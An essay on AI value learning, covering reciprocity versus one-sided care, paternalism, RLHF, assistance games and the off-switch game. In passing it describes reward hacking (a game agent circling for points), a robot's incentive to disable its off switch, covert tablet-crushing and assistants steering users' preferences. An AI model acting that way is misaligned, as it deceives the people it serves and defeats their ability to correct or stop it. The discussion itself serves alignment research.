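# Reciprocity and One-Sided Duties in Teaching AI Systems Human Values

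## How machines learn what people want, and what one party owes another

Value learning is AI research that tries to get a system to infer what people want or value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The evidence may be what people choose, what they say, or how they react to the system's mistakes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the worry behind this research. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

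Finding out what people want doesn't settle what one party owes another, or whether that obligation depends on getting anything in return. The two subjects overlap whenever a system has some idea of what would be good for a person and has to act on it.

A household robot looks after a man who lives alone. His doctor has prescribed a tablet each morning, but for the past week he has skipped it on most days. The robot can remind him, obey him if he has told it to drop the subject, or intervene, for example by phoning the doctor or crushing the tablet into his porridge. He is an adult of sound mind. He may have forgotten, the tablets may make him dizzy, he may have read something false about them, or he may have thought it over and decided against them. These reasons call for different responses, but an untouched pill box is consistent with all of them.

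Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes an early robot that faced a version of this choice. Its builders programmed it to decide whether to remind a patient again to take a drug, accept the patient's refusal or e-mail an overseer. It weighed the drug's benefit, the harm of going without it and the patient's autonomy.

### Goals, rewards and preferences

The obvious way to build such an assistant is to specify what it should achieve. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, designers do this with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for the system to maximise. In Gabriel's example of how this goes wrong, designers trained an agent to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent went round in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

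Nothing malfunctioned there. The score was a fair stand-in for racing well until a system optimized hard for it. The same problem could arise with the tablets. If designers reward the assistant for every dose the man swallows, hiding the tablets in his porridge becomes an attractive option. If they reward it for his good mood, it may never mention the tablets again. Designers can add rules to prevent each problem, but they have to think of those rules in advance, and Gabriel points out that even a goal that is almost right can be disastrous when fully optimized.

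In value learning, an AI system starts without a fixed reward function and learns one from evidence about people, usually evidence of their preferences. Economists and most AI researchers use "preference" to mean a ranking of one option above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard assumption that a person's choices directly show what they prefer, and that a single number can express how much they prefer it. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Once every option has a number, the system can try to maximise that number.

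Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are not basic, because people build them out of reasons and values. The man may skip his tablet because he hates feeling dizzy, in which case he would happily take a different drug that left his head clear. A record of skipped doses would not include his reason or show that he would accept another drug.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, the wider project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues gathered the papers by starting from four influential works, most of them on training with human feedback, so preference-based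 methods were bound to be common in the sample. Their annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, though it would take a lot of disagreement to explain proportions this high.

We can ask what the assistant should track without first settling on a definition of value. Gabriel distinguishes several candidates that people often group together as "what he wants", and an assistant could track any one of them perfectly and still go wrong by the others. If the man has said "stop bringing me those", his instruction is clear, but his intention may only have been that the assistant should leave him alone at breakfast. His revealed preference, on a week's evidence, is to go without the tablets. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well about them, which could be either to take the tablets or to refuse them.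 His interest, meaning what is objectively best for him, is presumably to take them, unless the side effects are worse than the illness. By values Gabriel means what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, so the man's right to refuse treatment matters as well as his health.

### Reciprocity and one-sided duty

Suppose the assistant has worked out what would be good for him. That alone does not explain why it should provide it.

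One possible reason is reciprocity, which means benefiting others on the condition or expectation that they do the same in return. *What Is Reciprocity?* (Schmidtz, 2006) starts from the philosopher Lawrence Becker's description of it as a disposition to return good in proportion to the good received and to make amends for harm done. Becker finds the norm in every recorded society, and Schmidtz lists gifts, friendships, citizenship and contracts among its forms. Becker describes a response to favours already received, but people can also act in expectation of a favour, as traders do. In both cases, what one party does for the other depends on what it has received or expects to receive. If the assistant worked this way, it would remind the man because he supplies something, perhaps a subscription fee or the data that its makers use to improve it. Once he stopped supplying it, the assistant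 would no longer have that reason to remind him.

A one-sided duty, or asymmetric duty, is a duty to another that does not depend on what the other does or could do in return. Parents have one towards a newborn, and a nurse has one towards an unconscious patient. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023) describes care as a relationship in which the carer, almost by definition, has capacities or resources that the other person lacks, and which does not demand reciprocity even implicitly. Many children do eventually look after their parents, but the parents' duty to them did not depend on this.

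A duty is different from a motive, because a nurse can do everything she owes to a patient she dislikes. The motive that would match a one-sided duty is one-sided concern, which means wanting to benefit another for their own sake, without expecting anything in return.

When applied to machines, "motive" has to be understood in a weaker sense. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes exchange from care by what counts towards an AI's payoff, the quantity its behaviour tends to increase. Under pure exchange, the AI gives people resources only in return for what they provide. Under care, it also gives because their payoff is part of its own. Mohseni makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems and treats a preference as a summary of what a system reliably does. That seems to be enough here, since the practical difference between exchange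 and care is what a system would keep doing once people had nothing left to offer it.

### Evidence, motive and who counts

Debates about whether AI systems should deal with people through give and take or through care tend to run three questions together:

- Where does the system get its evidence about what is good for someone?
- Why does it act on that evidence?
- Whose good counts?

A view can be reciprocal about evidence but one-sided about motive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as Mohseni reports his position, proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. Because it is uncertain, it defers when people step in to control it. This is reciprocal about evidence, since the machine acts, the person responds and the machine adjusts. It is entirely one-sided about motive. The machine learns what to aim for from the person's corrections, but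 it does not help in return for them. It would have the same objective if the person had nothing to give it.

The opposite mixture, in which evidence passes in only one direction but the motive is exchange, is more familiar. A streaming service can learn what its viewers like by recording what they play. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many designers of recommender systems assume the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. That inference requires no conversation. The company keeps serving its viewers because they pay.

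Gabriel asks whether a system that promotes people's interests should consider only people now alive or also those not yet born, and whether it should consider other animals. A strict believer in reciprocity would count only those who can give something back, which excludes the unborn. But people often follow a reciprocal rule among those who can give back and a one-sided rule toward some who can't. For example, neighbours might take turns driving one another to hospital and also drive a bedridden man who will never take a turn. Reciprocity explains what the drivers owe each other, but not why they drive him.

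Extending moral concern to others need not change whose preferences an AI system follows. A system that follows the preferences of people alive today will look after future generations to the extent that those people care about them, and Gabriel expects that support to weaken for the more distant future. He thinks it is better to hold that future people matter in their own right.

The most harmful confusion is probably between having evidence of what is good for someone and being motivated to pursue it. A system can really care about someone and still be wrong about what is good for them, as a devoted assistant could be wrong about a person's tablets. A system can also keep asking questions without having the person's good as its goal, as a salesman does to make a sale.

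### When help becomes interference

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. An act or omission is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good.

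Crushing the tablet into the porridge meets all three, even if the man never notices, because a person who is unaware of an act has not consented to it. Telephoning the doctor is harder to classify, because whether the call interferes with his autonomy may depend on whether he had a right to keep the matter to himself. Dworkin accepts that if the definition depends on such questions, it is no longer purely descriptive.

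A single reminder hardly interferes with a person's choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein classes reminders as nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that predictably change behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly altering the incentives. But the builders of the medication robot described in Scientific American treat reminding a patient too often as a violation of autonomy.

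Under Dworkin's condition about reasons, an act is paternalistic only if it is done for the person's own good. If the manufacturer had the assistant push the tablets only to avoid a lawsuit, the man might have every right to complain, but not of paternalism. Paternalism is therefore a risk for systems that act for people's sake, while a system that serves people only for what it gets in return has different faults.

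Many people think paternalism is sometimes justified but disagree about when. Soft paternalism permits interference only where a choice may be uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism sometimes permits it even when the choice is both informed and voluntary. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge whom nobody can warn in time; in Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to hold him back even then.

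On the soft view, the assistant may press the man to find out whether he has forgotten the drug, misunderstood it or decided against it. Once it is clear that he understands what the drug does and does not want it, the assistant must accept his decision. On the hard view, it could go further if enough were at stake.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism by the kind of mistake that justifies stepping in. Weak paternalists would correct a poor choice of means, as when the man hopes to live to ninety but wrongly believes that the tablets do nothing. Strong paternalists would also step in when they think his ends are mistaken, so they might overrule him for preferring a clear head to the extra years.

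The soft paternalist's policy depends on finding out whether the person understands the risk and accepts it. In the bridge example, the difficulty was that nobody could talk to the man. An assistant that cannot ask the person, or cannot trust the answer, cannot tell when to stop intervening.

### Three positions

One position is that a system should learn what people value from their choices. This is mainly a view about evidence, and it is attractive because choices are observable and plentiful. It covers little about motive, except that designers have made satisfying those preferences the system's goal.

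A second position is based on reciprocity, which takes two easily confused forms. In Russell's form, people and machine exchange information, which they can do even when the motive is purely one-sided. The other form relies on mutual need. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that where AI complements human work, people remain indispensable to producing value and so keep their bargaining power.

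The third position is that AI should be built to care about people without expecting anything back. According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compares the care needed to a mother's for her baby, and expects an AI without it to replace humanity. This position is about the AI's motive, and an AI with that motive would still need evidence about what the people in its care want.

The positions differ most when one side is far stronger. An AI system that no longer needs anything from people has nothing to gain in exchange for treating them well, and Mohseni concludes that mutual benefit then depends on the system being aligned with them. A system can act out of concern for people without needing them, but if it cannot check what they want, it may become paternalistic. Infants, people with advanced dementia and future generations raise a different difficulty because they make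 few or no choices to learn from and have little or nothing to trade. There is also a practical question of whether current assistants give way, override or ask when a person turns down good advice.

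## Learning from people's choices

The case for taking a machine's goals from people's choices starts with the fact that people act on things they know about themselves and the machine doesn't. A man who skips his tablets every morning knows how dizzy they make him and how much he minds. His assistant doesn't, but it can learn something about both from his behaviour, even if he never explains himself. People are usually the best judges of their own wishes, and this approach doesn't require anyone else to decide for them what a good life contains.

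Gabriel sees practical advantages too. A machine can observe people's choices, economists have long studied how to use such evidence, and a machine that has learned someone's preferences can respond in real time. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Russell among those who endorse human preferences as the target. Russell's machine stays uncertain about what those preferences are, so a person's later behaviour can correct its mistakes, which isn't possible when designers fix the goal in advance.

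### Inferring wishes from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, designers usually supply the reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to determine the reward function someone is optimising, given measurements of their behaviour over time, a definition that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes from Andrew Ng and Russell.

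Since nobody optimises perfectly, researchers usually assume that people choose noisily. The standard model, Boltzmann rationality, makes an option more likely the more the person values it, but leaves some chance of a worse choice:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

Dividing each of these quantities by their sum over all the options turns them into probabilities. β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to always choosing that option.

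Suppose the man has two options each morning, to take the tablet or skip it, and skipping is worth one unit more to him. With β = 1 he skips 73% of the time, and with β = 3 he skips 95% of the time. The robot has to infer his preference from these choices. Say it starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that he prefers skipping by one unit and that he prefers the tablet by one unit. With β = 1, each skipped dose multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, and each dose he takes divides them by the same amount. After a week of five skipped doses and two taken, the robot assigns a 95% probability to the hypothesis that he prefers skipping.

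With β = 0.1, which describes a very erratic man, the robot is only 57% confident after the same week. How much it learns from him depends on how reliable it thinks he is. It can't work that out from his behaviour alone, because the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so a reliable man with a mild preference can behave exactly like an erratic man with a strong one.

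The same formula covers many kinds of evidence besides repeated choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence, since someone made the effort to line them up. To learn from such behaviour, a robot needs to know which options the person had and how each corresponds to something the robot could do.

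Some kinds of behaviour reveal more about a person's preferences than others. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room containing a rug. If a person compares two routes to the right place, only one of which crosses the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the destination. If the person demonstrates a route, the robot learns more, because the person chose it over every other route they could have taken. But the robot has to guess what those other routes were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if a man doesn't take a tablet because he can't get the childproof cap off the bottle, a robot that assumes he could have taken it would wrongly infer that he preferred not to.

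### Learning from comparisons

People often cannot demonstrate what they want but can recognise the better of two attempts. For two options, A and B, the noisy-choice formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians use to turn paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Here the scale of the scores already includes β. Only the gap between the scores matters, so an answer that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 about 73% of the time, as does an answer that scores 12 against one that scores 11.

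Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses this formula. Annotators read pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, so that the formula gives the annotators' choices the highest possible probability. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

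The annotators who make the choices are mostly not the people the chatbot will serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that annotators usually judge how well an answer follows an instruction, or how truthful or harmless it is, rather than report what they want for themselves. RLHF therefore uses the mathematics of preference to learn something closer to a marking scheme. Developers also pool the judgments of many annotators, which is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking.

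The formula treats mistakes as random noise, which enough data will average out, but annotators can also share a bias, such as a weakness for flattering answers. More comparisons would then only reinforce the high scores that the reward model gives to flattery. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less. That should help where developers can tell which comparisons to distrust.

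### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that learning a person's reward function by passive observation has two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could adopt that person's reward function and seek coffee for itself, when its fixed objective should be to maximise the person's reward. Second, someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A person who wanted the robot to learn would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

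Their alternative, which researchers now generally call an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ in Θ describes one thing the human might want;
- a single reward function, R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
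- a starting distribution, P₀, over the first state and θ;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

At the start, chance fixes θ and the human observes it. The robot knows only the distribution it came from. At each step both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies, one for each player, maximises the expected value of

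R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step t. For the man with the tablets, θ would describe how he weighs a clear head against extra years of life.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the probabilities the robot assigns to the possible values of θ, so the robot does not need to remember the whole history of the game.

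In one of their examples, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would do best to make two paperclips. A robot that took this as an expert's demonstration would learn only that θ is above one half. If it thought all such values equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50.

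She does better by making one paperclip and one staple. She loses 0.04 on her own turn, but a robot that understands why she did it will make the mixed batch. Her choice is informative only because she would have chosen differently had she cared more about one of the two. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on everything the person would have done had they wanted something else.

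### Why a robot might let itself be stopped

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth zero.

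Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to phone the man's doctor. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the call would be worth 10 to him and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10, perhaps because he would feel betrayed. The man knows which of the two values is correct.

| Robot's choice | Call is good for him (70%) | Call is bad for him (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone straight away | 10 | −10 | 4 |
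| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the call and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting wins because he allows the call when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Compared with phoning straight away, it saves the 3 units that the robot would expect to lose on bad calls. Compared with switching off, it gains the 7 units that the robot expects from good ones. The robot's incentive to wait is its advantage over the next best option, so it is the smaller of the two:

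Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0 }

Δ is never negative if the man always chooses what is best for him. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the call could be either good or bad. If the robot were certain, Δ would be zero, and waiting would neither help nor harm.

The result holds only if the man's decision depends on whether the call is good. If he tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, half the value of phoning, so the robot would do better to phone without waiting. The incentive to wait therefore weakens as people make more mistakes, and a sufficiently confident robot will stop waiting.

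Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose among. They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

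### Whose payoff it is

In an assistance game, the robot's reward is, by definition, the person's reward. The robot has no other payoff, so the person has no separate reward to offer or withhold. The game is therefore not a form of exchange, though it can look like one because the two parties take turns, learn from each other and do better together than apart. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot the same objective, to maximise the human's utility.

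Economists study a similar relationship between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as an employee. The employer has to offer wages and bonuses because the employee has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that artificial agents are different. In their account, the robot's incentives differ from the person's only because the person knows something that the robot does not. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in and would not need to negotiate with the robot.

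The machine's motive is therefore already one-sided, more so than in Mohseni's account of care, where the person's payoff is only part of the AI's own. Someone who wants machines to learn from choices and someone who wants machines to care about people can agree about why a machine should help, but they disagree about what it should count as helping. On the first view, the person determines what counts, and the machine adds no view of its own about what is good for them.

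The mathematical model can simply assume that both players receive the same reward, but engineers still have to build a machine for which this is true. A chatbot trained with RLHF learns to score well with a reward model, which may be a poor match for what any user wants.

The robot's deference is also limited, because it waits for the man's answer only because that answer is good evidence about his welfare. Nothing in the game gives him a right to refuse. A nurse who accepted a patient's refusal only because patients tend to know best would likewise fail to recognize the patient's right to refuse, although this would rarely show in what she did.

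### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players earn a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one.

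A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after a player corrected AssistanceZero by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

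Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, because this gave it a clearer signal to learn from. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from building so it could place the blocks itself. A shared reward had removed that incentive, but even a small separate reward for the assistant's own work restores it.

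They also tested the noisy-choice model against real behaviour. They used a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality to train one simulated player to build a known house. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. It was also far worse at predicting people's moves than models trained on recordings of people. The best assistants came from training with simulated players that combined the two approaches. Knowing someone's goal was not enough to predict how they would pursue it, which is a problem for any method that infers the goal from behaviour.

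Minecraft is an easy test in other ways, because each player had one correct blueprint, could see it throughout and never changed their mind. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply to the game. They argue that assistance games would suit chatbots better than RLHF, because RLHF rewards single replies and so discourages clarifying questions, and because people can be fooled into rating an unhelpful answer highly. They sketch a version for language models, in which messages are the moves and task descriptions are the possible values of θ, but had not tried it.

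Others have since taken up the idea. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the assistant represents the user's intent in ordinary language and decides when a question is worth asking. Its tests use simulated users, but the assistant's model of them is deliberately imperfect, as its model of real users would be.

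Existing chatbots do not reliably act as if they are playing such a game. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how much language models narrowed down a user's task through conversation before committing to an answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models committed after one to three turns, having learned almost nothing about which task the user meant. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models took six to eight turns and learned more. However, on a set of computer-terminal tasks, the larger Qwen model was confidently wrong in 17.9% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one.

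### Compulsion, ignorance and pressure

All of these methods assume that a person's choices reflect what they want, with some noise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Gabriel points out that people may choose things that harm them because they don't know about the harm, are addicted, give far too little weight to the future, or want to hurt themselves.

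A preference ranking doesn't capture these distinctions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships. The choice looks the same whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Likewise, an hour of compulsive scrolling looks the same as an hour someone wanted to spend scrolling.

One reply is to build a better model of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many errors as the sensible use of limited time and attention. A machine could then give more weight to decisions that someone thought about for longer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still discovering what they like. It assumes that a person's average error in estimating their own reward shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. This assumption seems reasonable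 for a man in his first month on a new drug, but much less so for a gambler, who may not bet any more wisely after a thousand bets.

Better modelling cannot always determine what people want from their behaviour alone. A man who wants his tablets but systematically does the opposite of what he wants would behave exactly like a man who wants to skip them, because reversing his preferences and making β negative leaves every probability in the noisy-choice formula unchanged. Nobody believes that a man who skips his tablets is systematically doing the opposite of what he wants, but the data give no reason to reject that explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a general preference for simpler explanations does not rule it out. They hope that assuming people use their limited resources sensibly will rule it out.

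Another reply is to aim for informed preferences instead, which need not mean abandoning reward functions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) observes that a reward function could represent any of the targets on Gabriel's list, and that methods that try to remove cognitive biases arguably target informed preferences already.

But somebody has to decide what counts as being informed. Edelman and colleagues argue that every attempt to clean up preferences relies on standards from outside those preferences, as when economists set aside choices made under addiction. Gabriel adds that a fully informed and clear-headed person may still want to harm themselves or others. He also notes that people have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live, and that people who have known only hardship may come to want very little. Better information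 would not obviously change these preferences.

I think this objection succeeds against the claim that a machine can take its goals from choices alone. It is weaker against a more modest version, in which designers use as few outside standards as possible. The machine could make sure the man knows what the tablets do and then ask him which of his past choices he stands by.

### Wants that form in the asking

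Asking him raises a different problem, because he may not have an answer until somebody asks. If the robot asks whether he would give up a clear head for three more years of life, he may never have compared the two, and his answer may depend on how the question is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes cannot turn their reasons and values into a preference. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. That person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. A reward function that gives each option a single number can't represent this, so it will rank them anyway.

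Preferences also change, but the original definition of an assistance game makes θ static. Smart and colleagues criticise current methods of fine-tuning language models for treating preferences as static too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly addresses this with a version in which a new θ can be drawn at random each round, from a process that changes over time. This version would cover, for example, a man who feels differently about his tablets in winter.

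Preference changes that the machine itself causes are harder to deal with. A system that earns reward for satisfying people's requests has an incentive to steer them towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that optimising for a person's current preferences can still shift those preferences, and that nobody has found an obvious line between legitimate and illegitimate influence. Edelman and colleagues note that after a long conversation with a model, it can be difficult to distinguish what the user wanted from what the model suggested and the user accepted.

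Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat people's preferences as evidence, not as the target. They think a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. They accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

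Edelman and colleagues want machines to represent values along with the reasons behind them. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. People might name kindness or support, whereas a vote would record only which outcome they favoured. The researchers concede that such approaches are still mostly theoretical. The interview could also shape the answers people give.

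### People who leave no record

Some people make few choices or none. The noisy-choice method starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates those probabilities after each observed choice. Without choices, the probabilities don't change, so the result depends entirely on the designers' starting assumptions. Gabriel raises a milder form of the problem for emergencies. People face them so rarely that their ordinary behaviour gives little indication of what they would want in one, even though mistakes may matter most then.

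A defender of learning from choices can look for indirect evidence. A woman with advanced dementia made decades of choices before she became ill, and her house may show what she cared about, as the row of shoes did. But an infant has no such past, and neither do people who will be born in two centuries.

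## Learning through give and take

A machine can also learn about values from how people treat one another. An infant makes no choices that a machine could learn from, but the people around it do. A father who gets up four times a night gives up sleep for a child who has never done anything for him, and anyone watching can estimate how much weight he gives to the child's welfare. This evidence includes cases where what is good for one person is bad for another, which a study of one person's choices leaves out.

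### How much people count for each other

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) tries to explain how children learn to make such trade-offs. Children hear few general rules. They mostly watch adults put one particular person ahead of another, not always consistently, yet they learn to judge cases involving people they have never met.

In the model that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose, people have recursive utility functions, which means that one person's utility can include the utility of others. Take the daughter of the man who skips his tablets. In the simplest version,

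her utility = her own welfare + w × his welfare

where w is the weight she gives him. Suppose she gives up a free Saturday, which costs her 4 units, to take him to a clinic, which is worth 10 units to him. That makes sense only if w is at least 0.4. If she wouldn't do the same for a neighbour who would benefit just as much, the neighbour's weight is probably lower. She might have misjudged the cost or been in an unusually good mood, so the learner updates probabilities, as the robot did with the skipped doses.

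A child could not learn a separate weight for every pair of people. In the model, the child instead uses hierarchical Bayesian inference to infer how much weight people give to general principles, such as favouring relatives, favouring their own group or counting everyone. The child updates its beliefs about particular people's principles by watching what they do, then uses those beliefs to predict how strangers will behave. One Saturday is good evidence of how the daughter treats her father, weaker evidence of how she treats her other relatives, and very weak evidence of how families in her town behave.

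The weights have to be learned because societies disagree about them. Some regard hiring a brother over a stranger as corruption, while others would be shocked by someone who hired the stranger.

A learner can know how other people weigh each other's interests without knowing which weights to adopt. A robot that watches someone make coffee should not start wanting coffee, and it should not necessarily adopt the values of a nepotist it observes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that children use two principles to choose their own weights. Under external alignment, they take on the values of the people they care about. Under internal alignment, they revise their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, someone who grew up disregarding outsiders and then befriends one may start giving more weight to the whole group.

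External alignment alone could not explain moral change. If everyone only copied the people they loved, the weights in a society would drift towards the average, and nobody would come to value a group that their elders had ignored. Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within about a generation, which is easier to explain if people also revise their principles after getting to know someone.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take on the concerns of those they love. In *Moral alchemy* (2017), participants considered behaviour that mattered more to a loved one than to them. They judged it more morally important than the same behaviour outside a caring relationship, and were more likely to infer that third parties would think it wrong. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied the approach to machines, with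 a model for self-driving vehicles that learns from people's moral judgments and generalises to new cases.

If a machine chose its values the way these children do, those values would depend heavily on the people around it. Through external alignment, it would learn the prejudices of whoever it cared about, and internal alignment would correct them only if it was also attached to people outside that circle. Designers would therefore have to decide whom it cares about at the start. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also treat the inclination to give others' welfare some weight as part of human nature, not as something children infer. The child learns from how people treat each other, but its concern for them does not depend on getting anything in return.

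### An agent that cares conditionally

A later model makes the concern itself conditional. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated agent that values other players' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility function is

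Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

where Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent gives to j having the same kind of utility function, and the sum runs over all the other players. If the agent is certain that j is a fellow reciprocator, it counts j's payoff as equal to its own. If it is certain that j is not, it ignores j's payoff completely.

Nobody can see anyone else's utility function, so the agent has to infer it from behaviour. Besides reciprocators, the basic contest includes selfish players, who count only their own payoffs, and altruists, who count everyone's payoffs equally, whatever the others do. A reciprocator meeting a new player starts by assigning a 50% probability to the player being a reciprocator and 25% to each of the other types.

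In the simplest game, Alice and Bob each decide whether to keep what they have, which changes nothing, or give up 1 unit so that the other gets 3. For a reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3B, so it gives whenever B is above one third. B starts at 50%, so a reciprocator would give at first. An altruist would also give, and a selfish player would keep.

Bob watches what Alice does and works out how likely each type would have been to do it. He multiplies those likelihoods by his earlier probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows what he concludes if, one time in ten, players do the opposite of what they intended.

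| What Bob has seen | Alice is a reciprocator | Alice is an altruist | Alice is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Alice keeps | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 17% | 75% | 8% |

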